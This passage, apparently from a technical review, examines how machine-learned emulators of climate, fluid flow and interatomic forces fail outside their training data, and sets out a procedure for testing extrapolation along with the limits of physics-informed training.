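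When Rasp and colleagues trained a network on half a year from each climate, it worked in both climates and at the temperature steps between them. The network trained only on the original climate also worked with a new pattern of warm and cool ocean, even though some areas were 3 °C warmer than in training. Errors in the average temperature of the lower atmosphere stayed below 1 °C. A likely reason is that winds even out temperatures high above the tropical ocean, so a warm patch raises them less than warming everywhere does.

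The missing seasons and El Niño events probably made both tests harder than they would be with real data, which cover a wider range of conditions. Some later schemes also rescale their inputs so that the two climates overlap more.

### Weather forecasts started in 1955 and 2049

In *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024) ran ten-day forecasts with GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and an early version of AIFS, starting from every day of 1955, 2023 and 2049. The initial states for 1955 came from ERA5, those for 2023 from ECMWF's operational analysis, and those for 2049 from a physics-based simulation, which also served as the verification reference. The year 1955 was about 1.4 °C cooler than 2023, and the simulated 2049 was about 1.5 °C warmer.

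Errors in the forecasts of near-surface temperature grew about as fast in 2049 as in 2023. They were larger in 1955, but the forecasts were still skilful. Rackow and colleagues suggest that the processes that shape weather over a few days change little as the climate warms.

Forecasts of the global average temperature were less reliable. In the 2049 forecasts, it fell by 0.04 °C per day with AIFS and 0.07 °C per day with Pangu-Weather. Pangu-Weather's forecasts also cooled by 0.03 °C per day in the other two years, so the warmer climate accounts for about 0.04 °C per day of its drift. In the 1955 forecasts, the average rose by 0.3 °C over ten days with both GraphCast and AIFS. Apart from Pangu-Weather's constant cooling, the global averages moved towards the climate of the training data.

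In 2049, GraphCast's strong warming over the tropical oceans offset its cooling over land, so it seemed to have no drift overall. Over land, the drift in all three models resembled the map of differences between 2023 and 2049. All three also cooled strongly over the Weddell Sea, near Antarctica, where the simulation had lost sea ice. None takes sea ice as an input, so their forecasts there reflected the usual ice cover.

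A change of dataset could also cause a drift, but when Rackow and colleagues took all their starting states from the same simulation, they found a strong cold bias only in 2049. The good short-range scores are less certain because the simulation used a version of the IFS, and AIFS and GraphCast had been fine-tuned on IFS data, which may have helped them imitate the simulation. All the evidence about the future comes from one year of one simulation.

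Some emulators already run too cold in today's climate. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (Landsberg and Barnes, 2025) examined forecasts over land for five northern winters, from December 2020 to February 2025. The second version of FourCastNet was too cold by an average of 0.35 °C two days ahead and 0.45 °C nine days ahead. Pangu-Weather's average cold bias was 0.26 °C at two days and 0.07 °C at nine. Both models' forecasts most resembled ERA5 temperatures from 15 to 20 years earlier.

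The lag in years probably overstates the problem. The test winters came at the end of the record, so a forecast that was too cold matched an earlier period, but one that was too warm had no later period to match. A mix of cold and warm errors therefore looks like a lag, even for Pangu-Weather at nine days, whose average bias was small. The forecasts also started from the US weather service's analyses but were compared with ERA5, and a difference between the two could explain part of the bias.

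FourCastNet's hottest tenth of forecasts was 0.91 °C too cold, while its coldest tenth had almost no bias. Landsberg and Barnes suspect that the training data contained too little modern heat. A uniform cold bias combined with blurring could produce the same pattern. If every forecast were 0.45 °C too cold and blurring also pulled both ends of the range inwards by 0.45 °C, the hot end would be 0.9 °C too cold and the cold end would be correct.

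### How a model can be right for days and wrong for decades

A ten-day forecast gets most of its warmth from the starting state. In a long simulation, that warmth has to come from the model's response to the ocean, sunlight and greenhouse gases. A simple equation shows why training on short forecasts barely tests this response. Let S be how much warmer the sea surface is than its average in the training data, and T the same for the air over land. Suppose the air adjusts to the ocean over a time τ:

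dT/dt = (S − T)/τ.

An emulator that ignores S lets the air return to the training average instead. If it starts from the correct state, its error after a time t is

e(t) = S(1 − e^(−t/τ)).

The table gives this error for an illustrative τ of 30 days.

| Ocean warming, S | After 6 hours | After 2 days | After 10 days | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 °C | 0.004 °C | 0.03 °C | 0.14 °C | 0.5 °C |
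| 1.5 °C | 0.012 °C | 0.10 °C | 0.43 °C | 1.5 °C |
| 4 °C | 0.033 °C | 0.26 °C | 1.1 °C | 4.0 °C |

The ocean warming in the training data is only about as large as in the first row. If ordinary two-day errors are about 1 °C, ignoring the ocean raises them to only 1.0005 °C, so training does almost nothing to teach the network the response. Yet after a year in the warmest case, the emulator misses all of the warming. The middle row is close to the 0.4 °C that AIFS lost in ten days in 2049, although the real atmosphere adjusts on many timescales and other faults could cause a similar drift.

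### Warming the sea surface by 2 and 4 °C

Climate researchers often test a model by running it with observed sea surface temperatures, then again with the whole ocean warmer. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) organised such a test for eight learned models from six groups. The models were trained on ERA5, nearly all of them on years up to 2014, and then simulated 1979 to 2024 from monthly sea surface temperatures and sea ice. Each group ran the simulation five times and could repeat it with the ocean 2 and 4 °C warmer. The 4 °C runs were compared with CM4, a physics-based model from the US Geophysical Fluid Dynamics Laboratory (GFDL).

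In physics-based models, air over the ocean warms about as much as the water, and air over land warms more. The table compares the learned models' responses with their results for 2015–2024. It leaves out a coarser version of the hybrid model NeuralGCM.

| Model | Recent warming, 2015–2024 | Response to a warmer ocean |
|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM, 1-degree version | Captured fairly well | Close to CM4, with extra warming over land |
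| DLESyM | Captured fairly well | Close to CM4, with extra warming over land |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Captured fairly well | General warming, without the extra over land |
| ACE2.1 | Underestimated | Too little over the ocean, cooling over land |
| cBottle | Underestimated | Too little over the ocean, cooling over land |
| MD-1.5 | Underestimated | Too little over the ocean, cooling over land |

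The three models that cooled the land had also underestimated the warming of the last decade. A warming trend that is too weak in a held-out warm period may therefore be an early sign of a wrong response to a warmer climate. The evidence is limited, because there were only seven models and DLESyM's training data included the first 18 months of that decade.

Most of the learned models matched ERA5's average climate better than CM4 did, partly because they were trained on ERA5 and CM4 was not. Some of these models still cooled the land, so a good score for the average climate did not rule out that error.

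NeuralGCM's equation solver may explain its good result, but DLESyM did about as well with neural networks alone. Accumulated error also isn't the only cause of failure. Nvidia's cBottle generates each snapshot of the atmosphere from the sea surface temperature and other inputs, without stepping forward in time, and it still cooled the land.

The set-up may have affected the results too. A network needs a number at every grid point, so the groups had to choose what to enter as "sea surface temperature" on land. cBottle used 290 kelvins (about 17 °C) everywhere on land and kept that value when the ocean warmed, which created an artificial contrast at the coasts. DLESyM filled the land with values from the nearest oceans and warmed them as well, which could have helped it warm the land for the wrong reason. But ArchesWeather also used fixed values and did not cool the land, while ACE2.1 cooled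 the land even though it needed no filler. Henn and colleagues conclude that the networks' designs must also matter.

The true response to such warming is unknown, and CM4 is only one physics-based model. We can use its result to judge cooling over land implausible, but not to determine which of two reasonable responses is better.

### Separating the effects of the ocean and carbon dioxide

Henn and colleagues left carbon dioxide out of the models' inputs. Its concentration rose steadily throughout the training period, so a network could infer the date from it and memorise when particular El Niño events occurred. A network could also attribute to carbon dioxide the warming that reached the air through the ocean.

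Let C be the rise in carbon dioxide, in units that make C equal to the ocean warming S throughout the training data. The rules

T = 1.2S and T = −0.2S + 1.4C

then fit every training example equally well. If the ocean warms by 4 °C while carbon dioxide stays the same, the first gives 4.8 °C of warming over land and the second gives 0.8 °C of cooling.

ACE2, a climate emulator from the Allen Institute for AI, takes sea surface temperature, sea ice, sunlight and carbon dioxide as inputs. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) found that it reproduced 80 years of global temperature trends, but that its responses to the ocean and to carbon dioxide, taken separately, were not entirely realistic.

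Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, studied how the emulator ACE2 responds to each of these. They used versions trained on SHiELD, a physics-based model from GFDL, so they could check ACE2's output for any input against SHiELD's. When they held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level and let the ocean warm as observed, ACE2's global air temperature rose by only about 0.3 °C from 1980 to 2020, much less than SHiELD's. With the ocean 4 °C warmer, ACE2 simulated cooler land, although earlier work had found its rainfall response surprisingly realistic.

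Another version failed in the opposite case, although it accurately simulated a settled climate at three times the recent carbon dioxide level. *ACE2-SOM* (2024) describes this version, which couples ACE2 to a slab ocean, a layer of water that stores heat but has no currents. The model was trained on climates that had settled at one, two and four times the recent carbon dioxide level.

Clark and colleagues then abruptly quadrupled carbon dioxide. In SHiELD, the stratosphere cooled by about 7.5 °C over 60 days, while the air below warmed slowly with the ocean. In ACE2-SOM, the stratosphere reached its final state in less than 15 days and the lower atmosphere in about 90, before the ocean had time to warm. Global rainfall in ACE2-SOM also fell by almost 1 millimetre per day, a drop about ten times too large, mainly because a built-in correction reduced the rain to balance the water budget.

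Clark and colleagues traced these failures to the training data, in which the ocean and carbon dioxide had always changed together. They ran nine new five-year SHiELD simulations in which the ocean warmed by 1 °C per year while carbon dioxide jumped to a new level every 30 days:

X(t) = 2^n(t) X₀.

Here X₀ is one, two or four times the 1997 level, and n is a random number between −2 and 2. A new version of ACE was trained on 90 years of data, a third of them from these runs. With the ocean 4 °C warmer, the typical error in its map of temperature change was 0.22 °C. It also correctly predicted the speed of the response to quadrupled carbon dioxide. A copy trained on 90 years of data without these runs did worse on both tests.

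This is strong evidence that the training data caused much of the problem. It does not show that the emulator can extrapolate, because the new runs included oceans up to 5 °C warmer than usual, so the test combined familiar values in a new way.

The link with carbon dioxide can't be the only cause either, because land cooled in ACE2.1, which does not take carbon dioxide as an input. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (October 2026) confirms that ACE2.1 did not properly learn the historical warming from sea surface temperatures. Hiding some inputs and removing global averages during training improved the model's results outside the training data.

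Another approach is to calculate the effect of carbon dioxide instead of learning it. *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators* (2026) adds heating from a physics-based radiation program to ACE at every step. Clark and colleagues report that this produced the expected early changes in rain and evaporation with the ocean held fixed. Nobody has shown that it works in long simulations with an ocean that responds.

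### Drift when the ocean can respond

A fixed ocean hides many errors because it keeps pulling the air above it back to a realistic temperature. If the ocean can respond, an error in the energy reaching it changes its temperature, which changes the atmosphere. In *ACE2-NEMO* (2026), ACE2 ran with a full physics-based ocean model. Global air temperature was realistic until 1980, but the sea surface then cooled while the real one warmed, probably because ACE2 exaggerated a decline in the sunlight reaching the surface. El Niño was also far too weak.

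Some failures appear only after centuries of simulated time. The new version of ACE ran with a slab ocean for 1,000 years in each of four climates. Three of the runs were stable. In year 506 of the fourth, after about 740,000 steps, winds in the stratosphere fluctuated and almost all the water there disappeared within a year. The global temperature near the surface then rose by 1.6 °C in about eight years, though the inputs had not changed. Clark and colleagues have not found the cause.

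Seasonal forecasts, which fall between weather forecasts and climate simulations, have exposed a different weakness. The North Atlantic Oscillation is a shifting pressure difference between Iceland and the Azores that strongly affects European winters. ACE2 struggled to forecast the winter of 2009/10, when the oscillation was at its lowest for more than a century. In the Met Office's *machine learning model demonstrates promising seasonal forecasting capability*, Adam Scaife, a co-author of the seasonal study, attributes this to conditions beyond the training data and the lack of underlying physics.

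From September 2009 onwards, the Met Office's physics-based system forecast a negative NAO for the winter, according to *Seasonal forecasts of northern hemisphere winter 2009/10*. It predicted the direction correctly, but not necessarily the strength. One winter is also too little evidence to distinguish a failure to extrapolate from bad luck, because chance plays a large part in any single season.

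### Designing a warming test

The choice of held-out years matters more than their number. Landsberg and Barnes tested ACE2 on 1996–2010 and found that its simulated northern winters over land were 0.35 °C too cold. But ACE2's training data included years before and after that period, so the test climate was within the training range. The result suggests a bias towards the average of the training data, which including carbon dioxide as an input did not prevent. To test extrapolation, the held-out years have to be the warmest, as in the test by Henn and colleagues.

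Even the warmest decade is only a few tenths of a degree warmer than the one before it, so the tester also needs to impose larger changes. Steps of 1 °C, like those Rasp and colleagues used, show how much warming it takes for the response to start going wrong, whereas a single run at 4 °C shows only that it has gone wrong by that point.

The result to compare is the response,

R = average of the warmed run − average of the control run,

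at each place and for each variable. An emulator that is 1 °C too cold in both runs can have a perfect response, while one with a perfect present-day climate may not respond at all. Weather noise limits the precision of R. If yearly averages at a place vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 °C, two 40-year runs give R to within about √(2/40), or 0.22 °C. Several runs from different starting states reduce the noise.

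Near-surface temperature over the ocean is a poor measure of an emulator's skill because the prescribed water temperature largely sets it. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) leaves it out for this reason. Temperatures over land and higher in the atmosphere are more informative, and so is the radiation leaving the Earth, which determines how the ocean would respond.

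Oceans also warm unevenly, so testing only uniform warming is not enough. Researchers can warm one patch of ocean at a time and measure the change in outgoing radiation. ACE2 can complete a standard set of these runs in 2.3 days on one graphics processor, according to *Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions* (2025). In the same paper, the version trained on ERA5 gave a reasonable map of responses to warming individual patches but probably underestimated the radiation response to historical warming.

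The tester should also change each input separately, starting with the ocean and carbon dioxide, and check which of the other inputs affect the climate. Some causes of climate change may be missing from the inputs or the training data. *GCMagicc v1* (2026) notes that SamudrACE, which couples ACE2 to a learned ocean, was trained on a simulation with constant pre-industrial conditions. Its training data therefore contained no response to rising greenhouse gases. ACE2 has no inputs for methane or for aerosols, the airborne particles that cool some regions more than others, so a user comparing scenarios can't enter differences in either.

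## Testing emulators of fluids, materials and other physical systems

Emulators of much simpler systems than the atmosphere also fail outside their training data. The drag on a sphere in a moving fluid is an example small enough to calculate by hand. It depends on the Reynolds number,

Re = vd/ν,

where v is the speed, d the sphere's diameter and ν the fluid's viscosity divided by its density. Re compares the fluid's inertia with its viscosity. Engineers express the drag force F as a coefficient, C = F/(½ρv²A), where ρ is the fluid's density and A the sphere's cross-section.

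In slow flow, theory gives C = 24/Re. An emulator fitted to Reynolds numbers up to 0.1 can learn this rule and be wrong by at most 3% in that range. The table compares the rule with the Schiller–Naumann formula, C = (24/Re)(1 + 0.15 Re^0.687), a standard fit to measurements.

| Reynolds number | Slow-flow rule | Schiller–Naumann | Error of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 240 | 247 | −3% |
| 1 | 24 | 27.6 | −13% |
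| 10 | 2.4 | 4.2 | −42% |
| 100 | 0.24 | 1.09 | −78% |
| 1,000 | 0.024 | 0.44 | −95% |

For a sphere 1 millimetre wide in water, these Reynolds numbers correspond to speeds from 0.1 millimetres to 1 metre per second. At the top speed the emulator underestimates the drag 18-fold, because the flow has changed regime. Fast flow separates from the sphere's surface and leaves a wake of low pressure, which causes most of the drag. Slow flow closes smoothly behind the sphere, so data from slow flow contain no wakes from which the emulator could learn this effect.

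The Schiller–Naumann formula for the drag coefficient of a sphere is also accurate only within a limited range. At a Reynolds number of 100,000, far beyond the data used to fit it, the formula gives about 0.1, while the true coefficient is nearly 0.5. Near 300,000 the true coefficient drops abruptly to about 0.2, and data from slower flows contain no sign of this drop.

### Neural operators

A conventional program solves an equation of fluid flow or heat by taking one function, such as the starting temperature along a rod, and calculating another, such as the temperature at later times. A neural operator learns this mapping from solved examples. Once trained, it can produce solutions for new starting conditions, forcings or parameters without solving the equation again.

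The Fourier neural operator (FNO) splits its input into waves. Each layer turns a field v(x) into

v_next(x) = s( W v(x) + Σ R_k v̂_k e^(ikx) ),

where v̂_k is the strength of the wave with wavenumber k, R_k and W are learned matrices, and s is a simple nonlinear function. The sum covers only the longest waves. Training can set R_k properly only if the data contain enough energy at wavenumber k. Such emulators can therefore have excellent ordinary test scores and still break down when a new forcing puts its energy at scales that were rare in training, as *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Operators via Observable Spectral Error Decomposition* (2026) notes.

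DeepONet uses two networks. In the form that *GeONet* (2022) gives, the solution for an input function u is

G(u)(x, t) ≈ Σ B_k(u(x₁), …, u(x_m)) T_k(x, t).

The "branch" network B takes the input's values at m fixed points, and the "trunk" network T takes the place and time of interest. Every predicted solution is a weighted sum of the trunk's same patterns T_k, which may be unable to represent a front much sharper than any in training.

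Shikhman (2026), in *Diagnosing Failure Modes of Neural Operators Across Diverse PDE Families*, compared these two designs with a convolutional neural operator, which combines local patterns at several scales. The study trained 50 networks of each design on each of five equations, 750 in all, and then changed the conditions. It measured robustness by the degradation factor,

D = worst error under the change / error on ordinary test cases.

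The FNO had the lowest error on ordinary test cases for all five equations, but this did not predict how it would respond to the changes.

| Equation | What happened outside the training conditions |
|---|---|
| Poisson (steady fields) | The FNO degraded most with noisy inputs and new grids. The convolutional design, worst on ordinary cases, stayed stable. |
| Black–Scholes (option prices) | DeepONet, worst on ordinary cases, was the most robust. The convolutional design failed badly on new kinds of payoff. |
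| Nonlinear Schrödinger (waves) | All three designs struggled when the nonlinearity was stronger than in training. |
| Navier–Stokes (fluid flow) | All three coped with lower viscosity but degraded substantially in long rollouts. |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky (chaotic waves) | The FNO degraded most in long rollouts and DeepONet least. |

The degradation factor favors networks that start out inaccurate. If one network's error rises from 10% to 20% and another's from 1% to 5%, the first has the better factor even though the second's forecasts are still more accurate. Some of DeepONet's apparent robustness may come from its larger starting errors.

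Shikhman also derives a limit on how errors build up in a rollout. After m steps, the error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(m−1)),

where ε is the largest one-step error and L is the most by which the network can enlarge a difference between two states in one step. With a one-step error of 0.1%, the limit after 100 steps is 2% if L is 0.95, 10% if L is 1 and 260% if L is 1.05. An ordinary test measures the one-step error but not L. The limit also applies only while the rollout stays among states where ε holds.

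Emulators often work slightly outside their training range. *Neural-POD* (2026) describes a network that learns the basic patterns that combine to form solutions. After training on viscosities from 0.005 to 0.01, the network still produced patterns at 0.004 that matched those from a conventional method. Going from 0.005 to 0.004 raises the Reynolds number by only a quarter, while the drag example covers a factor of 10,000.

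A DeepONet for flow between two plates had an error of 0.88–1.64% on an oscillating forcing that its developers had left out of training. *Solution of the Newtonian plane Couette flow with dynamic wall slip* (2026) concludes that the network has learned the solution operator instead of interpolating. One forcing is too little evidence for that, because a forcing can be absent from the training data and still resemble others that are in it.

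Inputs with finer detail than the training data cause more trouble. *φ-DeepONet* (2026) presents a DeepONet variant for problems with sharp interfaces, trained on random input functions with a mean of 1 and a length scale of 0.2. Its predictions stayed stable when the mean changed but became less accurate as the length scale shrank. *Frequency Bias and OOD Generalization in Neural Operators* (2026) tests the FNO and DeepONet on waves with frequencies outside the training data. The FNO's errors were concentrated at medium and high wavenumbers, while DeepONet's grew more gradually and evenly. This fits the FNO's design, which has separate weights for each wavenumber.

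*Airfoil2Vec* (2026) tests a wing section whose thickness, curvature and point of greatest curvature were all outside the training range, and describes the predicted flow as still useful for engineering. *Physics-Informed Deep Neural Operator Networks* (2022) describes an FNO variant for biological tissue that was trained on large deformations and tested on small ones. Its error was 16.78%, against 16.80% for a classical formula, so it lost its advantage over the much simpler model when tested outside its training range.

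### Emulators pretrained on many equations

Some developers now train a single emulator on solutions to many equations, and users then fine-tune it on a smaller set of solutions to their own problem. *Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* (2026) names Poseidon (2024) and Walrus (2025) as prominent examples. The idea is that processes such as diffusion occur in many equations, so what a network learns from one can help with another.

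*PDEformer-2* (2025) trains an emulator on samples that can each come from a different equation. To generate them, it starts with eight general equations, each with many terms, and randomly sets coefficients to zero or one, which switches terms off or on. It tests the emulator on specific equations with and without fine-tuning.

*Generalizing PDE Emulation with Equation-Aware Neural Operators* (2025) describes a smaller experiment that is easier to interpret. The researchers trained emulators on four one-dimensional equations, then tested them on coefficients outside the training range and on Burgers' equation, which was absent from training:

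∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x = ν ∂²u/∂x².

But the equations in the training set already contained the parts of Burgers' equation. The term u ∂u/∂x, which steepens waves, occurs in the Korteweg–de Vries equation, and the diffusion term occurs in the advection–diffusion equation. Success on Burgers' equation would therefore show that an emulator can recombine known processes, much as the climate emulator ACE did after training on separate changes in ocean temperature and carbon dioxide. To test whether an emulator can handle new physics, researchers would have to use an equation with a term that no training equation contains.

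### Forces between atoms

Learned interatomic potentials predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces between them. They replace density functional theory (DFT), an approximate quantum-mechanical calculation that takes far longer. The energy is a sum over atoms, each contribution depending on the positions and elements of its neighbours, and the force on atom i follows from the slope:

E = Σ E_i(neighbours of i), f_i = −∂E/∂r_i.

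General-purpose potentials cover most of the periodic table. Developers trained the early ones mainly on calculations that move atoms step by step into the nearest stable structure, which is a local minimum of the energy. Most of the training examples are therefore close to these minima.

*Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (Deng, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested three such potentials, M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE-MP-0, on atomic arrangements away from energy minima. All three tended to underestimate energies and forces, making the energy landscape too flat. They predicted vibrations that were too slow in more than 90% of 229 crystalline compounds. They also underestimated most of the energy barriers that magnesium ions must cross to move through a crystal, with average errors of 0.30 to 0.49 electronvolts (eV). The rate at which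 ions cross a barrier is roughly proportional to exp(−barrier/k_BT), where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature, a barrier 0.30 eV too low therefore makes simulated ions cross about 100,000 times too often.

Because the error was consistent, Deng and colleagues could correct part of it with little data. They plotted CHGNet's forces for one compound against the DFT forces and found a slope of 0.86, where 1 would be correct. Multiplying the predicted energy by a constant fitted to a single additional atomic configuration raised the slope to 0.965. But the average force error fell only from 0.190 to 0.166 eV per ångström, so most of the error did not come from incorrect scaling. Retraining all the weights on ten structures reduced the average error to 0.125. Both corrections used data from the compound on which they were tested.

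Rescaling by a constant factor also can't correct a potential that predicts an energy maximum where there is a minimum. *Local topology hallucinations in universal machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Liu, Wang and Shen, November 2026) reported that MACE, CHGNet and a newer M3GNet share errors of this kind. Liu, Wang and Shen displaced the atoms of a crystal in a chosen direction and checked whether it would spring back. When all three potentials predicted that it would, DFT gave the same result in 15 of 15 cases, but when all three predicted that the crystal was unstable, DFT gave the same result in only 5 of 14.

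Some of these false instabilities led to apparently new stable structures. Liu and colleagues checked ten of these with DFT, and nine reverted to the original structure. Someone searching for new materials could report such structures as discoveries. Agreement among potentials is therefore weak confirmation, as it was among the three weather models all trained on ERA5. The researchers chose their cases partly by what the potentials predicted, so these fractions are not error rates for materials in general. A newer potential, SevenNet-Omni, avoided all three false instabilities they tested it on.

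Newer potentials have improved because their training data contain more disturbed structures, but their accuracy still depends on which disturbed structures they were trained on. *FP-DeErr* (Amirian, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven potentials on atoms under strong forces, which indicate a structure far from equilibrium. On the MatPES dataset, the average error in the size of the force was 0.98 eV per ångström for the original M3GNet and 0.27 for the recent DPA4. Potentials trained on MatPES had errors of 0.16 to 0.43 on that dataset but 0.51 to 0.70 on disturbed structures from another dataset, OMat24. Several potentials trained on OMat24 had errors of 0.10 to 0.20 on the OMat24 structures.

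Pressure is a clearer measure of distance from the training data. *Universal Machine Learning Potentials under Pressure* (Loew, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) tested eight potentials at up to 150 gigapascals (GPa), slightly more than the pressure at the bottom of the Earth's mantle. The best, eSEN, had an energy error of 4.1 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom at zero pressure and 41.7 at 150 GPa. Fine-tuning on compressed crystals reduced the error at 150 GPa to 32.4 but raised the error at zero pressure to 24.6.

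In October 2026, De Breuck, da Silva and colleagues extended the test to newer potentials in *Pressure-transferable universal machine-learning potentials*. At 25 GPa, five published potentials were almost equally accurate, with average errors of 56 to 68 meV per atom. The table shows their errors at 150 GPa, along with those of two versions of the team's own potential, Tuga-FF. The errors are in enthalpy, which is energy plus pressure times volume.

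| Potential | Average error, meV per atom | Median error, meV per atom | Share of errors above 1 eV |
|---|---|---|---|
| M3GNet | 381 | 261 | 15% |
| CHGNet | 570 | 334 | 20% |
| MACE | 1,937 | 202 | 5% |
| QET | 3,136 | 356 | 40% |
| TensorNet | 4,976 | 6,392 | 57% |
| Tuga-FF, without compressed crystals | 69 | 43 | 0.4% |
| Tuga-FF, with compressed crystals | 21 | 9 | 0.2% |

M3GNet, CHGNet, QET and TensorNet all learned from the same data. TensorNet was the most accurate of the four at ordinary pressure but by far the least accurate at 150 GPa.

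The two versions of Tuga-FF share a design and were equally accurate at ordinary pressure. Adding compressed crystals and some other structures to the fine-tuning data cut the average error at 150 GPa by two-thirds. De Breuck and colleagues conclude that the problem is the coverage of the data, not the architecture. Their table supports only the weaker conclusion that better coverage helps a great deal, because the Tuga-FF version without compressed crystals also did far better than the other five models, and errors differed thirteenfold among networks trained on identical data.

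Machine-learned interatomic potentials may still tend to be too soft, but the evidence depends on the reference simulations. *Benchmarking Universal Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials for Temperature-Dependent Elasticity* (Lebeda, Drahokoupil and colleagues, 2026) tested nine potentials on heat-resistant carbides. At 300 kelvins, one measure of stiffness was lower than in the reference simulations in 97% of cases. However, those simulations packed the atoms more tightly than three other sets of quantum calculations did, which would make the reference crystals too stiff.

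### Weak baselines and missing failures

An emulator's speed is the reason to accept some risk outside its training range, so it has to be actually faster than a conventional solver. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed papers that used machine learning to solve fluid-related equations and that compared its speed with a conventional solver's. Of the 76 papers that claimed to beat the conventional solver, 60 (79%) had used a weak one for the comparison.

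They applied two rules. The comparison must be at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the conventional method must be efficient for that equation. Researchers often break the first rule by timing their emulator against the high-precision solver that produced its training data. That solver would also run much faster, possibly by orders of magnitude, on a coarser grid with lower accuracy, so this comparison doesn't show that the emulator is faster at equal accuracy.

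McGreivy and Hakim then repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger solvers, which outperformed the emulators in seven. The original FNO's speed advantage on a two-dimensional flow fell from 1,000-fold to 7-fold. The original DeepONet went from 24 times faster than the solver to 10 times slower on a simple transport equation. These figures exclude the computing time needed to produce training data and train the network. A 1,000-fold speedup may justify using an emulator that needs checking outside its training range, but if the speedup is only 7-fold, running the solver may be simpler.

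Failures are also hard to find in the literature. Of the 232 abstracts in a random sample that mentioned positive or negative results, 220 mentioned only positive ones and none mentioned only negative ones. Of the papers that claimed a speed advantage, 80% mentioned it in the abstract. Physics-informed neural networks, which train on the equation itself, are known to be slower than conventional solvers on these problems, but only 8% of 60 papers about them mentioned relative speed in the abstract.

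The review's search ended in April 2023 and excluded weather and climate, so its percentages do not apply to GraphCast or its successors. McGreivy and Hakim also did not examine tests outside the training range. If researchers report such tests as selectively as they report speed, isolated successes, such as the one on the oscillating plate flow, are weaker evidence than they seem.

### A test procedure

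1. Choose the dimensionless numbers that mark the regimes. For drag this is the Reynolds number. For particles carried by a flow, it is also the Stokes number, the time a particle takes to adjust to the flow divided by the time the flow takes to change around it. Dimensionless numbers can also reveal when ordinary inputs occur in a new combination. Suppose the training data for a 1-millimetre sphere include speeds of 1 metre per second in an oil 1,000 times as viscous as water, and speeds below 1 millimetre per second in water. Every Reynolds number is then 1 or less. A speed of 1 metre per second in water combines two familiar values, but its Reynolds number is 1,000.

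2. Split the data by regime and not at random. AirfRANS, a collection of 1,000 simulated flows around wing sections, has both kinds of split. In the random one, 800 cases are for training and 200 for testing. A new value falls outside the range of 800 earlier ones with probability 2/801, so on average only half a test case lies beyond the training range of Reynolds numbers. Another split, which *GLOBE* (2025) describes, trains on Reynolds numbers from 3 to 5 million out of a full range of 2 to 6 million. A third trains on wing angles from −2.5 to 12.5 degrees out of −5 to 15.

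3. Check that the split crosses a real boundary. *NeurIPS 2024 ML4CFD Competition* (2025) describes leaving either AirfRANS range as a sharp change of regime. That is plausible for the largest angles, where the flow may begin to separate from the wing, but less so for a rise in Reynolds number from 5 to 6 million. The choice of variable matters too. In one experiment in *Learning the solution operator of standing waves with a Fourier neural operator* (2026), the withheld waves had heights that also occurred in training, and only another parameter, ε, showed that they were outside the range.

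4. Keep a second set of test cases inside the training range, and plot the error against the distance from that range. For the Reynolds number, a suitable distance is log₁₀(Re/Re_max), where Re_max is the highest value in training. The drag emulator's error is 3% at distance 0, 13% at 1, 42% at 2 and 95% at 4.

5. Report the error itself as well as its growth. In *Benchmarking Compositional Generalisation for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), force errors on one set of withheld molecules rose about tenfold for most potentials. The error of one called UMA barely rose, but it had been relatively high to begin with. The median and the share of very large errors should accompany the average, since a few extreme failures account for most of MACE's average error at 150 GPa.

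6. Run simple alternatives on the same cases. De Breuck and colleagues started each potential from a structure close to the right answer. At every pressure they tested, the five published potentials made the volume less accurate than it had been at the start, so returning the input unchanged would have been better.

7. Spend a few reference calculations on the predictions that matter most. Liu and colleagues needed only two per predicted instability. They moved the atoms a small distance h each way along the direction in question, calculated the forces F along it with DFT, and obtained the curvature k ≈ [F(−h) − F(+h)]/2h. A positive k means that the crystal springs back. This exposed 9 of 12 predicted instabilities as false, with 36 calculations for 18 crystals, where a full calculation of all the curvatures would have taken 780.

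## Choosing physical constraints and knowing what they guarantee

A few reference calculations can expose an emulator's errors outside its training data, but they don't repair them. One way to repair them is to use physics that also holds outside that data. Developers can penalise a network for breaking a physical law, correct its output so that it obeys the law exactly, use an equation solver for part of the calculation, or rewrite the inputs so that new conditions resemble those in the training data.

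### Penalties during training

A physics-informed neural network (PINN) takes a place and a time as input and returns the solution there. Its loss has one term for the data and one for the equation. For Burgers' equation,

L = average of (u(xᵢ, tᵢ) − uᵢ)² + λ × average of r(xⱼ, tⱼ)², with r = ∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x − ν ∂²u/∂x².

The first average covers the known values uᵢ. The residual r measures how far the network's solution is from satisfying the equation, and λ sets the weight given to this error. Training software calculates the derivatives directly from the network, so the second average needs no data.

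This makes the method attractive for extrapolation. A network with data on pendulum swings of up to 20 degrees could also train on the equation of motion at 150 degrees. If the equation holds there and training succeeds, we have good reason to expect the network to be right.

Training often fails, though. Take a wave that travels at speed c without changing shape, so that ∂u/∂t + c ∂u/∂x = 0 and the true solution is sin(x − ct). Suppose the network's wave instead fades to nothing by time T:

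u = (1 − t/T) sin(x − ct).

This matches the starting wave exactly. Its residual is −(1/T) sin(x − ct), which has a mean square of 1/(2T²). If T is 10, the mean squared residual is only 0.005, while the mean squared error of the solution is 0.17. If T is 100, the mean squared residual is 100 times smaller, but the error is the same. Training can stall near solutions like this one.

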